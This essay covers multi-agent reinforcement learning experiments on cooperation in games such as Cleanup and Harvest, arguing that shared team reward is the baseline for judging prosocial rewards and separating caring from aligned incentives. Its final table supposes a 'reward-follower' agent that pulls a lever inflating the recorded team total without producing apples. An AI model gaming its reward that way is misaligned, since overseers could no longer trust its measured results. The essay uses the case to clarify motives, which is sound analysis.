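# Shared team reward as a baseline for judging cooperation experiments with artificial agents

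## The experiments and the claim they are asked to support

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared world. To study cooperation, researchers in this field build a small simulated world in which selfish behaviour leaves everybody worse off, let the programs learn there, and look for a change that gets them to cooperate. Often the change is an extra "prosocial" reward, which a program receives when it treats others fairly or when they do well. Some readers take such results as evidence about people. They reason that if a simple built-in drive plus learning is enough to make programs cooperate, similar drives plus learning may also explain human kindness and fairness. Whether the experiments support that conclusion depends on what they measure and on what else would have produced the same measurements.

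### Agents, rewards and games

An *agent* is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings and picks an action. Its *policy* is the rule that gives each available action a probability based on what the agent observes. In the experiments discussed here, a neural network computes those probabilities. A *reward* is a number the agent receives after a step, and the *reward function* is the code that computes it. Training adjusts the policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

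The *return* is the sum of an agent's rewards over one episode, meaning one run of the game from start to reset. If agent $i$ receives $r_t^i$ at step $t$ of an episode lasting $T$ steps, its return is

$$R^i = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t^i .$$

In training, agents usually maximise a discounted version of this sum, in which a reward $t$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ a little below 1. Distant rewards therefore count for less. They are also harder to learn from, because the agent has to work out which of its many earlier actions produced them (the credit assignment problem).

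The reward function is a small part of the program but has a large effect on the outcome. Steven Byrnes, in *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, illustrates this with AlphaZero, a program that learns board games. A reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing trains a strong player. If the two numbers are swapped, the same learning code trains an expert at losing.

In a multi-agent game, several agents act at each step, and what happens next depends on all their actions. Each agent usually sees only the part of the world around it. Because the agents are part of one another's environment and are all learning at once, a policy that worked well earlier in training may fail later.

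*Individual reward* gives each agent only its own payoff from the environment, such as a point for eating an apple. *Shared team reward*, which many papers call common reward, gives every agent the same number, usually the sum or average of all the agents' payoffs.

### Cleanup and Harvest

Two games recur in this research. Both are gridworlds, flat boards of squares on which agents move, turn and fire beams. The rules given here come from *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018), where both games had five agents. In each game, an agent scores 1 point for every apple it eats.

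In *Cleanup*, apples grow in an orchard fed by a river some distance away. As waste collects in the river, apples appear more slowly, and once it covers 40% of the river none appear. Each episode starts just past that point, so no agent can eat until one has left the orchard to clean. (The paper's supplement gives the chance of a new apple as 0.125$x$ for a "saturation" of $x$, which agrees with the main text only if $x$ measures how far the river is from full.) Cleaning earns no points, so an agent does best by waiting among the trees while another cleans, but if all five agents wait, none of them gets anything.

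In *Harvest*, apples grow back on their own, at a rate that depends on how many other apples remain within two squares. The chance that an apple appears on an empty square at each step is 0.05 with three or more apples nearby, 0.02 with two, 0.005 with one, and zero with none. A new apple therefore takes 20 steps on average with three apples nearby and 200 with one, in a game that lasts 1000 steps. A patch stripped of all its apples stays bare until the game resets. An agent that spares the last apples in a patch gives up points now, and another agent may take those apples.

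In both games, agents can also punish one another with a beam that takes 1 point from the agent that fires it and 50 from the agent it hits.

Each game is a *social dilemma*: every agent gains by defecting, although all do better if all cooperate. Hughes and colleagues use a somewhat wider formal definition. Let $C(k)$ be the average payoff to an agent that cooperates while $k$ of the other agents cooperate, and $D(k)$ the payoff to one that defects in the same company. With $N$ agents, three things must hold:

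- Everyone cooperating beats everyone defecting: $C(N-1) > D(0)$.
- Cooperating among cooperators beats cooperating alone: $C(N-1) > C(0)$.
- Defecting beats cooperating, $D(k) > C(k)$, when few others cooperate (the paper's term is "fear"), or when many do ("greed"), or both.

Cleanup and Harvest add a problem of timing. Defection is the best policy over the next few steps, and the damage arrives later.

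The games have too many possible situations for anyone to calculate these payoffs by hand, so Hughes and colleagues estimated them by training agents with restricted options. In Harvest, they made some agents cooperate by barring them from picking apples where apples were sparse. In Cleanup, they made some agents free-ride by removing their ability to clean, and added a small group reward to get the others to cooperate. The resulting payoffs met the definition in both games.

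Both games remain in use. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt them in a library that trains agents at least 50 times faster than an earlier standard suite. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) also varies the rules. In its version of Harvest, an apple's colour and ripeness determine both its value and how fast it regrows, and the agents have to discover the pattern by playing.

### How researchers score cooperation

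Perolat, Leibo and colleagues (2017) introduced the usual scores in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*. They argued that no single number can track a group whose members have partly conflicting interests, so they proposed four scores. Hughes and colleagues kept three and, for Cleanup, added a count of the cleaning done.

*Collective return* is the total that the group earns per step, averaged over episodes (the $\mathbb{E}$ below):

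$$U = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} R^i}{T}\right].$$

Both papers describe this as an average over players, but the formula divides by the number of steps, not the number of players.

*Equality* is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, the standard measure of income inequality, applied to the agents' returns:

$$E = 1 - \frac{1}{N G}\sum_{i<j} \left|R^i - R^j\right| .$$

Here $G$ is the sum of all the agents' returns, and the sum over $i<j$ takes each pair of agents once.

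*Sustainability* is the average time at which agents collect their rewards. With $t^i$ the mean step at which agent $i$ receives something positive,

$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} t^i\right].$$

*Public contribution* is the number of waste cells cleaned, added up over agents: $P = \sum_i p_i$. (In the 2017 paper the letter $P$ stood for "peace", a measure of how seldom agents knocked one another out of play.)

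Suppose five agents play Cleanup for 1000 steps. Two of them do all the cleaning, 300 cells each, and eat 50 apples each. The other three stay in the orchard and eat 200 each. The group eats 700 apples, so $U = 0.7$, and cleans 600 cells, so $P = 600$. Six pairs of agents differ by 150 apples, for a total difference of 900, and $NG = 5 \times 700 = 3500$, so equality is $E = 1 - 900/3500 \approx 0.74$. If the agents eat evenly through the episode, $S$ is about 500. If they were playing Harvest and ate all the apples in the first 100 steps, $S$ would be closer to 50.

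If the same five agents took turns at the river and ate 140 apples each, collective return and public contribution would not change, and equality would rise to 1. Equality would also be 1 if each agent had eaten a single apple and the orchard had then failed, so a high equality score means little without the collective return. When one agent out of five takes everything, $E$ is 0.2, not zero.

Scores of this kind are now used well beyond gridworlds. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), which puts language models in charge of a shared resource, follows the 2017 paper in using several measures at once, including efficiency and a Gini-based measure of inequality. For Cleanup and Harvest, Guo and colleagues count cleaned river tiles and apples left standing. These measures are useful, but they only describe what a group did and what it earned, not why an agent went to the river.

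### The compact generator hypothesis

The *compact generator hypothesis* is the claim that a small set of innate drives plus learning is enough to produce human values. On this view, people can develop concerns such as honesty and loyalty to friends from these drives through a lifetime of learning, so the genome need not encode each concern separately.

Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has developed one of the most detailed accounts of this kind. His *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), since issued as a preprint (third version, May 2026), divides the brain into two parts. A "Learning Subsystem", which includes the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, starts out more or less random and learns within a lifetime. A "Steering Subsystem", mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains genetically specified circuitry, including the innate drives. These drives work roughly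 like a reward function, marking pain as bad and eating when hungry as good. Some of them are social, and Byrnes traces compassion, friendship, spite and the sense of fairness back to them.

In this account, learning adds desires. Byrnes's *Social drives 1* (2025) describes a desire as a learned concept that was active just before a reward and has come to seem good as an end in itself; his examples are world peace and a nap. No drive is specifically for world peace, so this is a theory of *value generation*, in which learning produces lasting concerns that the reward function did not spell out. However, the brain unlearns a desire if it stops predicting reward.

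The hard part is connecting the two systems. The genome cannot specify in advance which neurons will come to represent "my friend is upset", since each brain learns its concepts from scratch. Byrnes proposes a circuit that gets round this in several steps:

1. Innate detectors respond to faces, voices and the way people move, and switch on a signal that means, in effect, "thinking of another person". Learned predictors later switch on the same signal when the person is merely in one's thoughts.
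2. While the signal is on, attention to one's own bodily feelings lapses for a fraction of a second. Any feeling that the cortex represents at that moment is therefore likely to be the one it associates with the other person.
3. The Steering Subsystem registers that feeling as pleasure or displeasure. If a further setting marks the person as a friend, their pleasure brings positive reward and their displeasure negative reward. If it marks an enemy, the signs flip.
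4. The reward is larger when dealings with that person feel important.

The circuit produces compassion in its friendly setting and spite in its hostile one. Byrnes argues that it also produces a wish to be liked, because it fires most strongly at moments such as eye contact, when the other person is usually thinking about us. He then uses this wish to explain much of status-seeking and norm-following. The theory is appealing because it explains a lot of human social life with one circuit.

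The generator may be "compact" only in comparison with what it produces. Byrnes thinks humans probably have dozens of innate drives, and that several social ones lie outside this circuit. Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience*, a sympathetic account by another researcher, describes the brain's training signals as far more varied and elaborate than the reward functions of today's AI. It cites a 2023 study of mice that found a disproportionate share of the brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. Byrnes says he is very confident that the brain is divided into two systems, but much less confident about the specific social circuits, which he calls speculative and "oversimplified at best".

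His case rests on neuroscience, evolutionary reasoning and everyday experience, not on gridworlds. Someone might still turn to gridworlds for support because they have the features the hypothesis describes: a few lines of reward code, a general learning algorithm, and social behaviour that nobody programmed directly. Researchers can also delete one drive and rerun an agent's training from the start, which they cannot do with a person's upbringing. Hughes and colleagues say that one aim of their research is to better understand the individual biases that lead human groups to cooperate. A volunteer project took up Byrnes's programme more directly. *Brain-like AGI project “aintelope”* (2022) announced a collection of more than 60 candidate instincts to test in simulated agents. The project's members hoped to show that a few instincts can shape prosocial behaviour and, ideally, to see agents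 behave as if they had values like altruism or honesty.

In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on visible actions and the state of the world. He puts almost every reward function in the technical literature in this category, but argues that human social drives do not belong there, because they respond to what the brain is thinking. A prosocial reward calculated from apple counts is behaviorist in his sense. So whatever the agents learned, their success with it in Cleanup would be evidence about a much cruder drive than the kind he attributes to people.

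### The challenge from shared reward

Suppose the five agents in Cleanup have no prosocial drive, only a shared team reward. Every apple that anyone eats now raises every agent's reward, so cleaning benefits the cleaner, and agents that learn this will clean. Collective return and public contribution go up. Researchers already count on this effect. Guo and colleagues write that "to encourage prosocial behavior, we introduce common rewards", and Hughes and colleagues used a small group reward to obtain cooperators when they tested whether Cleanup was a dilemma. This does not require one agent to care about another, if caring means concern for another's welfare for its own sake. An agent could do all of it while pursuing only its own reward, which includes the others' apples. So when a study adds a prosocial drive and the same scores rise, the rise does not by itself show that the drive produced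 anything like caring. The drive may only have made cleaning more rewarding for the cleaner, as the team reward did. Hughes and colleagues object that shared reward is not a relevant baseline for their work, because it assumes away the individual altruism they want to explain. Even if they are right, one would expect a high cooperation score with or without caring, so evidence for caring has to come from something other than the score.

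## Shared team reward: why it produces cooperation and when it fails

Adding up the players' payoffs is enough to show how a shared team reward changes the choices in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the smallest social dilemma. In larger games the agents also have to learn, so a team reward can fail even though it removes the temptation to defect.

### A Prisoner's Dilemma with pooled payoffs

Two agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing the other's choice. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

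| What the agent receives | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Own payoff, if it cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Own payoff, if it defects | 5 | 1 |
| Sum of both payoffs, if it cooperates | 6 | 5 |
| Sum of both payoffs, if it defects | 5 | 2 |

With individual reward, an agent that defects gets 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Defection is therefore the *dominant* choice, meaning it earns a higher reward whatever the other agent does. Two agents that each maximize their own reward end up with 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

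If each agent receives the sum of the two payoffs, cooperating earns more than defecting against both a cooperator (6 versus 5) and a defector (5 versus 2), so cooperation becomes dominant. Using the average instead halves every reward and leaves cooperation dominant. Each agent still picks whichever action gives it the larger reward, and only the rewards have changed.

*Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning* (Radke, Larson and Brecht, 2022) gives a more general version. An agent that cooperates loses $c$ and gives the other agent a larger benefit $b$. When the two split their payoffs equally, each act of cooperation adds $(b-c)/2$ to each agent's reward. Mutual cooperation is then the only equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither agent gains by switching alone.

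A team reward favours whatever raises the total, which need not be cooperation by everyone. Suppose a lone defector got 7 instead of 5. With individual reward the game would still be a Prisoner's Dilemma, but the total would be 6 if both players cooperated, 7 if one defected and 2 if both did, so a team would do best with exactly one defector. Cleanup is somewhat similar. A group can do well when a few agents clean and the rest eat, so an agent that never visits the river may be doing what helps the team most.

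### How much sharing a game needs

Agents do not have to pool everything. Suppose each agent in the original game keeps a share $s$ of its own payoff and gives the rest to the other. Its reward is then:

- $3s + 3(1-s) = 3$ if both cooperate;
- $5s + 0(1-s) = 5s$ if it defects against a cooperator;
- $0s + 5(1-s) = 5 - 5s$ if it cooperates against a defector;
- $1$ if both defect.

Cooperating pays more than defecting against a cooperator when $3 > 5s$, which means $s < 0.6$, and against a defector when $5 - 5s > 1$, which means $s < 0.8$. So cooperation is dominant below 0.6. At exactly 0.6, it ties with defection against a cooperator and still pays more against a defector. Between 0.6 and 0.8, an agent does best by choosing the opposite of what the other chooses. The dilemma therefore disappears before the agents value each other's payoffs as much as their own, since at $s = 0.6$ a point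 for the other agent counts two thirds as much as a point of one's own.

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, call this threshold the game's *self-interest level*. It is the largest share of its own reward that each agent can keep while all of them still do better by cooperating. With $n$ agents, each keeps the share $s$ and divides the remainder equally among the others, so agent $i$ receives

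$$R_i' = sR_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j .$$

This scheme is called *reward exchange*. It is equivalent to individual reward at $s = 1$ and to shared team reward at $s = 1/n$, where every agent receives the average of all payoffs.

Their definition of a social dilemma requires the group's total reward to rise whenever one agent switches from defecting to cooperating. (The variant with a payoff of 7 does not qualify.) With a team reward, each agent receives that total divided by $n$, so its own reward rises too. In any game that meets the definition, the team reward therefore makes cooperation the better choice before any agent is trained, and in this sense cooperation under shared reward is a trivial result.

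Gridworlds are too complicated for this kind of algebra, so Willis and colleagues estimated the level by training agents in Clean Up, a version of Harvest and a game about mushrooms. They first trained a single agent on individual reward, then added others until the group was complete. The agents therefore began with selfish habits, which made the test harder. The researchers then lowered $s$ in stages and took as their estimate the largest value at which the collective return was not statistically worse than the best they measured. In one of the seven-agent games, the return jumped from 295 at $s = 0.33$ to 540 at $s = 0.29$, and further sharing brought no improvement.

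In the first stage of training, which used individual reward alone, groups of two to four agents kept up good returns in Harvest in all five runs. Groups of five to seven stripped the orchard. All agents share the loss from slower regrowth, so the picker's own share of it shrinks as the group grows. A Harvest experiment with two agents may therefore contain very little dilemma for a prosocial reward to solve.

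The self-interest level is a property of the game, and it helps to know it before crediting a prosocial drive with any result. If agents can keep 90% of their own reward and still do best by cooperating, even a small weight on others' payoffs will produce cooperation. In the seven-agent game just mentioned, they could keep only about 29%.

### Nine games, from individual to common reward

Guo and colleagues ran the comparison between individual and shared reward in all nine SocialJax games. Four of them are Clean Up and three versions of Harvest, each with seven agents. *Open* has no inner walls, *Closed* has two rooms with one entrance each, and *Partnership* has rooms with two entrances, so that guarding one takes two agents. The other five are:

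- *Coins* (two agents): any coin is worth 1 to the agent that takes it, but taking a coin of the other agent's colour costs that agent 2.
- *Coop Mining* (six agents): iron ore is worth 1 to a lone miner. Gold ore is worth 8 to each miner, but only if two to four of them dig it within three steps.
- *Mushrooms* (five agents): a red mushroom is worth 1 to the eater. A green one is worth 2, split among all agents, and a blue one is worth 3, split among everyone except the eater. An orange one costs every agent 0.2.
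- *Gift Refinement* (five agents): a token triples when one agent gives it to another. This can happen twice, so one token can become nine.
- *Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena* (five agents): agents collect "cooperate" and "defect" tokens, and their payoffs when they meet depend on the mix each one carries.

The main learning method was proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how much each update can change a policy. Each agent learned independently. Guo and colleagues varied how much another agent's payoff counted in each agent's reward relative to its own payoff, from 0 (individual reward) to 1 (common reward), and measured the average return.

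| Game | 0 (individual) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 (common) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 39 | 93 | 162 | 163 | 164 |
| Harvest: Open | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Harvest: Closed | 71 | 191 | 311 | 323 | 338 |
| Harvest: Partnership | 69 | 136 | 292 | 328 | 342 |
| Clean Up | 0 | 1260 | 1780 | 1310 | 970 |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 |
| Mushrooms | 232 | 342 | 415 | 410 | 398 |
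| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | 144 | 233 | 260 | 226 | 227 |

Common reward beat individual reward in every game, often by a wide margin. The amount of sharing needed to come within 5% of the best return varied a lot. A weight of 0.25 was enough in Coop Mining, probably because gold already gives each miner a large reward, while Harvest: Open and Gift Refinement needed full common reward.

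The behavioural counts moved in the same direction. In Gift Refinement, agents received an average of 0.03 gifts on individual reward and about 28 on common reward. In Mushrooms, they ate about 4 blue mushrooms on individual reward and about 20 on common reward. Guo and colleagues use the blue mushroom count to evaluate an agent's "willingness to sacrifice for the common good". With individual reward, eating a blue mushroom is a sacrifice, since the eater gets nothing and then cannot move for 20 steps. With common reward, a blue mushroom is worth 3 to the team, against 2 for a green one and 1 for a red one, and it is still the best choice per step of digestion. The agents that ate about five times as many blue mushrooms were therefore not sacrificing anything.

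Like Hughes and colleagues, Guo and colleagues also used shared reward to produce cooperators when they checked that their games were dilemmas. They mixed agents trained on common reward, as the cooperators, with agents trained on individual reward, as the defectors. The mixtures behaved as hoped. In Clean Up, for instance, apples grew only with at least three cooperators present, and beyond that point a defector could do better than the cooperators. This is a sensible way to test a game, but a "cooperator" in these diagrams is by construction an agent that was rewarded for the whole group's success. If agents with a prosocial drive behave like these cooperators, that is not evidence that they have a different motive.

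### Credit assignment and lazy agents

Clean Up is the exception in the table. Common reward raised the collective return from 0 to 970, but agents that gave others' payoffs half the weight of their own reached 1780. The gap is larger than the variation between runs (the standard deviations were 90 and 340). This is surprising because common reward trains agents to maximise collective return.

Guo and colleagues attribute the shortfall to credit assignment. Under a common reward, each agent's reward goes up whenever any of the seven agents eats an apple. Most of those apples are unrelated to what the agent just did, so its own contribution is hard to pick out. If the agents' payoffs vary independently and by similar amounts, the standard deviation of the total grows with the square root of the number of agents. An agent in a group of seven then needs roughly seven times as much experience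 as an agent on its own to detect an effect of the same size.

A rough calculation shows why a partial weight can help. Suppose each agent's payoff has standard deviation $\sigma$. The noise in an agent's reward is then $\sqrt{7}\,\sigma \approx 2.6\sigma$ with common reward and $\sqrt{1 + 6 \times 0.25}\,\sigma \approx 1.6\sigma$ with a weight of one half. An agent that eats an apple gets 1 in either case, so the half weight raises the signal-to-noise ratio from $0.38/\sigma$ to $0.63/\sigma$. Now suppose the agent's cleaning makes an extra apple grow, which any of the seven agents is equally likely to eat. On average, that apple is worth 1 to the cleaner with common reward and $4/7$ with the half weight, so the ratios are $0.38/\sigma$ and $0.36/\sigma$. The half weight therefore makes eating much easier to learn and cleaning hardly any harder.

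The cleaning counts are consistent with this explanation. Agents on common reward cleaned about 110 river tiles, while agents on the best mixture cleaned about 107 and earned nearly twice the return. A lack of cleaning therefore doesn't explain the lower return under common reward.

The learning algorithm matters too. Guo and colleagues also trained agents on the team's reward using *value decomposition networks*, which estimate the team's future reward as a sum of one part per agent. These agents cleaned only about 14 tiles, compared with about 134 for agents trained on the same reward with multi-agent PPO, in which a network that sees every agent's observations helps guide training.

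A related failure is the "lazy agent". An idle agent is rewarded when its teammates do well, so training reinforces whatever it was doing. Unlike a free-rider in the Prisoner's Dilemma, who gains by defecting, a lazy agent would earn more by doing something useful but has not learned this. Willis and colleagues added agents gradually and changed the reward in stages partly to avoid such failures, which would have distorted their estimates of how much reward sharing a game needs.

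Smaller teams do better than one large team in Cleanup, as we would expect if noise from teammates is the problem. Radke, Larson and Brecht divided six agents into one team of six, two teams of three, three teams of two, or six individuals. Agents shared reward equally within their team and not at all between teams. Over eight trials each, the teams of two and three both collected more than the single team of six, even though agents on different teams had partly conflicting interests. The team of six most often settled on four cleaners and two pickers, while the smaller teams tended to find the better arrangement of two cleaners and four pickers. With three teams of two, one pair relied on the other two pairs to clean, so the higher return came with some inequality.

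Radke, Larson and colleagues tried to explain this in *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (2023) by proving two opposing effects of team size. In some environments, a larger team makes an agent more likely to be rewarded for useful groundwork such as cleaning, because a teammate is more likely to be collecting at that moment. But as a team grows without limit, the average reward approaches a constant, and each agent's actions affect it less and less. Part of this second effect comes from dividing by the team's size, which a learner could undo by rescaling its rewards, but rescaling does not remove the noise from teammates.

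Their experiments show the same rise and fall. In a small test world with one state for preparing a reward and another for collecting it, a single agent achieved 25% of the best possible reward and a pair achieved 67%. Larger teams added little. In Cleanup, with a single team of varying size, rewards were highest with two or four agents, half of them cleaning and half picking. In a team of six, three agents cleaned, and two of them tended to work on the same stretch of river. The reward here is an average per agent, so it should eventually fall as more agents eat from the same orchard. The duplicated cleaning and the more random policies in larger teams are better evidence of a learning problem.

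Sharing rewards can also do harm where there was little need for it. *Sharing Rewards Undermines Coordinated Hunting* (2022) simulated predators with multi-agent reinforcement learning and found that selfish agents coordinated robustly, while shared rewards made coordination worse. With sharing, the predators had a free-rider problem, the benefits levelled off at a small group size, and sharing was not an equilibrium. The result may differ from Cleanup because a selfish predator can already gain by joining a hunt, whereas a selfish agent in Cleanup gains little by going to the river when others will share the apples.

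Shared reward can fail even in a game with only two agents. Malenfant and Richards, in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026), placed two agents on a small grid with two locked doors and a single key. Each agent earns 0.5 for opening its own door, and both earn a further 1 once both doors are open. The first agent to use the key therefore has to drop it for the other. It loses nothing by doing so and both agents benefit, so there is no dilemma. However, an agent that finds the key cannot tell whether the other left it there, and the reward for leaving it arrives only if the other agent finds it and has learned to open its door with it.

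Malenfant and Richards tried nine learning algorithms, several of them designed for credit assignment in teams. After training, all nine opened both doors less often than agents acting at random, and several learned never to drop the key. Telling agents whether they were holding the key and whether their door was open did not help. Reminding each agent of its own last action helped only the simplest kind of policy-gradient agent, which adjusts its policy directly towards actions that led to reward. Those agents could then learn the task, although their success varied a lot between runs.

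Malenfant and Richards also tested the individual and collective rewards separately, using the simple agents that could learn the task. With only the individual reward for opening a door, joint success disappeared. With only the collective reward, the agents had some success, but much less than with both. The individual reward seems to have helped them learn what the key was for. Here too, a purely shared reward was harder to learn from than a mixture, even though the agents' interests were already aligned.

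### When another reward scores higher

A prosocial reward may well beat a team reward, since a team reward can be hard to learn from. In SocialJax, Guo and colleagues compared the two by training agents with *social value orientation*, an intrinsic reward that penalises an agent when the balance between others' payoffs and its own departs from a target angle. The target ranges from 0° ("individualistic") to 90° ("altruistic").

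These results are only partly comparable with the ones above. In four games, returns at 0° were far lower than under individual reward, though the two should be similar: 12 against 39 in Coins, 210 against 446 in Coop Mining, 6 against 232 in Mushrooms and 23 against 144 in the Arena. One likely reason is that a 0° target penalises an agent whenever the others earn anything, which is harsher than individual reward, where their earnings are ignored. Guo and colleagues also tuned the strength of the penalty only at 90°. In the other five games, returns at 0° and under individual reward roughly agree, so comparing the results is more reasonable there.

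| Game | Individual reward | Orientation 0° | Orientation 90° | Common reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | 0 | 0 | 1411 | 970 |
| Harvest: Open | 67 | 80 | 255 | 420 |
| Harvest: Closed | 71 | 81 | 310 | 338 |
| Harvest: Partnership | 69 | 77 | 234 | 342 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 104 | 228 | 505 |

The altruistic setting scored lower than common reward in four of the five games and higher in Clean Up, where it still fell short of the 1780 that agents reached by giving others' payoffs half weight. In Harvest: Open, the altruistic agents left more apples unpicked than the common-reward agents (about 38 against 24), so they look more cooperative by that measure, but the group ate less. Guo and colleagues note that such agents may leave apples for one another, and in extreme cases may pick none.

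A clearer win for a prosocial reward comes from Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. They combined altruism and fairness in a single formula. For two agents with positive returns, each one maximises

$$u = \left(\alpha R_{\text{self}}^{\rho} + (1-\alpha) R_{\text{other}}^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}.$$

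The coefficient $\alpha$ weights the agent's own return, and $\rho$ controls fairness. At $\rho = 1$ the formula is a plain weighted average, and lower values favour more equal returns.

Wei and colleagues compared their new reward with individual reward, a shared reward that pays both agents the average (the "utilitarian" baseline), and the inequity-averse reward of Hughes and colleagues. In a two-agent Cleanup where the cleaning beam failed half the time, agents trained with the new reward collected 0.31 apples per step over ten trials, against 0.18 for shared reward, 0.14 for inequity aversion and 0.12 for individual reward. In two-agent Harvest, the new reward scored 0.72 and the shared reward 0.58, with all methods trained from the same random seed.

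The difference in Cleanup came from how the agents divided the work. With shared reward, one agent cleaned and the other ate in all ten trials, while with the new reward both agents cleaned in nine of the ten. The total amount of cleaning was nearly the same, but the shared-reward pairs got only 0.64 apples for each use of the cleaning beam, compared with 1.03 for the pairs with the new reward.

The shared-reward baseline did worse because its agents settled on a poor way of earning their own reward, which Wei and colleagues themselves call suboptimal. These agents were trained on the same quantity used to compare the methods. Leaving aside the discounting of later rewards, a pair that found the best joint policy for the average payoff would have had the highest collective return the game allows. The result therefore doesn't show that altruism and fairness gave agents a stronger motive to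 help the group.

Their tuning also favoured the new reward. The shared-reward baseline is the same formula fixed at $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\rho = 1$, but Wei and colleagues searched over both coefficients for their own method and chose $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\rho = 0.2$ for Cleanup. With that $\alpha$, the other agent's return counts for more than the agent's own. A search for the best $\alpha$ with $\rho$ held at 1 would have shown whether a plain mixture could do as well, as one did in Clean Up for Guo and colleagues. Since credit assignment gets harder as groups grow, a result with two agents also doesn't show how either reward would do with five or seven.

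The new reward scored 0.77 on equality of payoffs in Cleanup, while the shared reward scored 0.06 because one agent ate nearly all the apples. Better training would not necessarily close that gap, because a team reward is the same however the apples are divided. But Wei and colleagues wrote a preference for equal returns into the new reward's formula, so its more equal results are not surprising.

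Malenfant and Richards isolated the learning effect in an experiment. They gave agents an extra reward of 1 for dropping the key after opening their own door, and joint success rose faster than with the ordinary reward. Dropping the key was already the best thing an agent could do for itself, so the bonus resolved no conflict of interest and only gave the agent earlier feedback that it had acted correctly. A prosocial reward in Cleanup could raise the score in the same way, for instance by making the benefit of cleaning show up earlier or with less noise.

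So "trivial" describes only what we can learn about motives from a shared team reward. Agents can still be hard to train on that reward, and the score they reach in practice is not necessarily an upper bound. A prosocial reward that produces a higher score may only be easier to learn from.

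## Caring and aligned incentives as explanations of the same behaviour

An agent in Cleanup might clean the river because it cares whether the others eat, or because its own reward goes up when they do. In the second case, the agent has *aligned incentives*, meaning that the act that raises its own reward also benefits the others. The cooperation score can be the same in both cases, so a definition of caring has to refer to the agent's motive.

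### What counts as caring

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* starts by distinguishing *instrumental* desires from *ultimate* ones. A person has an instrumental desire because she thinks satisfying it will lead to something else she wants. For example, someone who wants an espresso and believes the best place to get one is on Main Street comes to want to go to Main Street. An ultimate desire does not come from this kind of reasoning. *Caring* is an ultimate desire for another's welfare, which means wanting the other to do well for its own sake.

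Caring does not require sacrifice. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism*, a man too ill to use his theatre ticket calls the box office so that someone else can have it, and he gives up nothing by doing so. Caring can also be mixed with other motives. A driver who slows down near children may be both concerned for them and afraid of prosecution. Much good conduct, however, involves no caring. Someone who returns a borrowed book on time simply to keep a promise acts from a moral motive, but not out of concern for the lender's welfare.

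Researchers also use "altruism" in weaker senses, including two that don't depend on motive. A Cleanup agent that has a shared team reward and spends the whole episode at the river benefits the others, which is enough for what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists as "helping altruism". "Behavioural altruism" also requires a sacrifice by the agent and no foreseeable compensation. The agent meets this definition if sacrifice and compensation are measured in apples, because it eats none, but not if they are measured in reward, because every apple the others eat adds to its own total.

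Biologists use the word differently again, calling an organism altruistic if its behaviour lowers its own fitness (roughly, its number of descendants) and raises that of others. As the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson argued in 1998, an organism without a mind can be altruistic in this evolutionary sense. A parent who wants a child to flourish for the child's own sake is psychologically altruistic, but not evolutionarily altruistic if the help that follows increases the parent's fitness.

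The economist Amartya Sen also distinguished *sympathy* from *commitment*. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) quotes his example. If knowing that others are being tortured makes you sick, that is sympathy. If it does not make you feel worse off, but you think it is wrong and are ready to do something about it, that is commitment. Sen called behaviour based on sympathy "in an important sense egoistic", and Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, explains why. An action based on sympathy benefits both someone else and the actor, who would not have done it without the personal benefit. Sen's test for commitment is therefore whether the actor would have made the same choice if she had not expected it to be the best one for her.

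Caring passes Sen's test, but so do other motives. As Peacock points out, someone may help another person in order to obey God's commandments. This is commitment, but the other person's welfare is not the final goal. A reward that goes up when others do well is closer to sympathy than to commitment. If an agent cleans only to collect that reward, its concern for the others is instrumental, even if it cleans reliably.

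### Two agents that behave alike in training

Suppose two agents share an orchard. At each step the first agent can pick, which gives it 1 apple, or clean, which gives its partner 3. The first agent's reward is the team total, so it earns a reward of 1 for picking and 3 for cleaning.

There could be two versions of this first agent. The *reward-follower* wants its own reward to be high. The *carer* wants its partner to do well, and gives the partner's welfare the same weight as its own. In training, both clean at every step, so every cooperation metric is identical. The table shows what each would do if the situation then changed and it knew.

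| Change after training | Reward-follower | Carer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Cleans | Cleans |
| The partner's apples no longer count towards the first agent's reward | Picks | Cleans |
| A new lever adds 4 to the recorded team total, but produces no apples | Pulls the lever | Cleans |
| Apples now make the partner ill, but still count towards the reward | Cleans | Picks |

In the second row, the reward-follower earns nothing by cleaning and 1 by picking. The carer still values its partner's 3 apples more than 1 apple of its own. The last row shows that caring about someone is different from wanting them to have apples.

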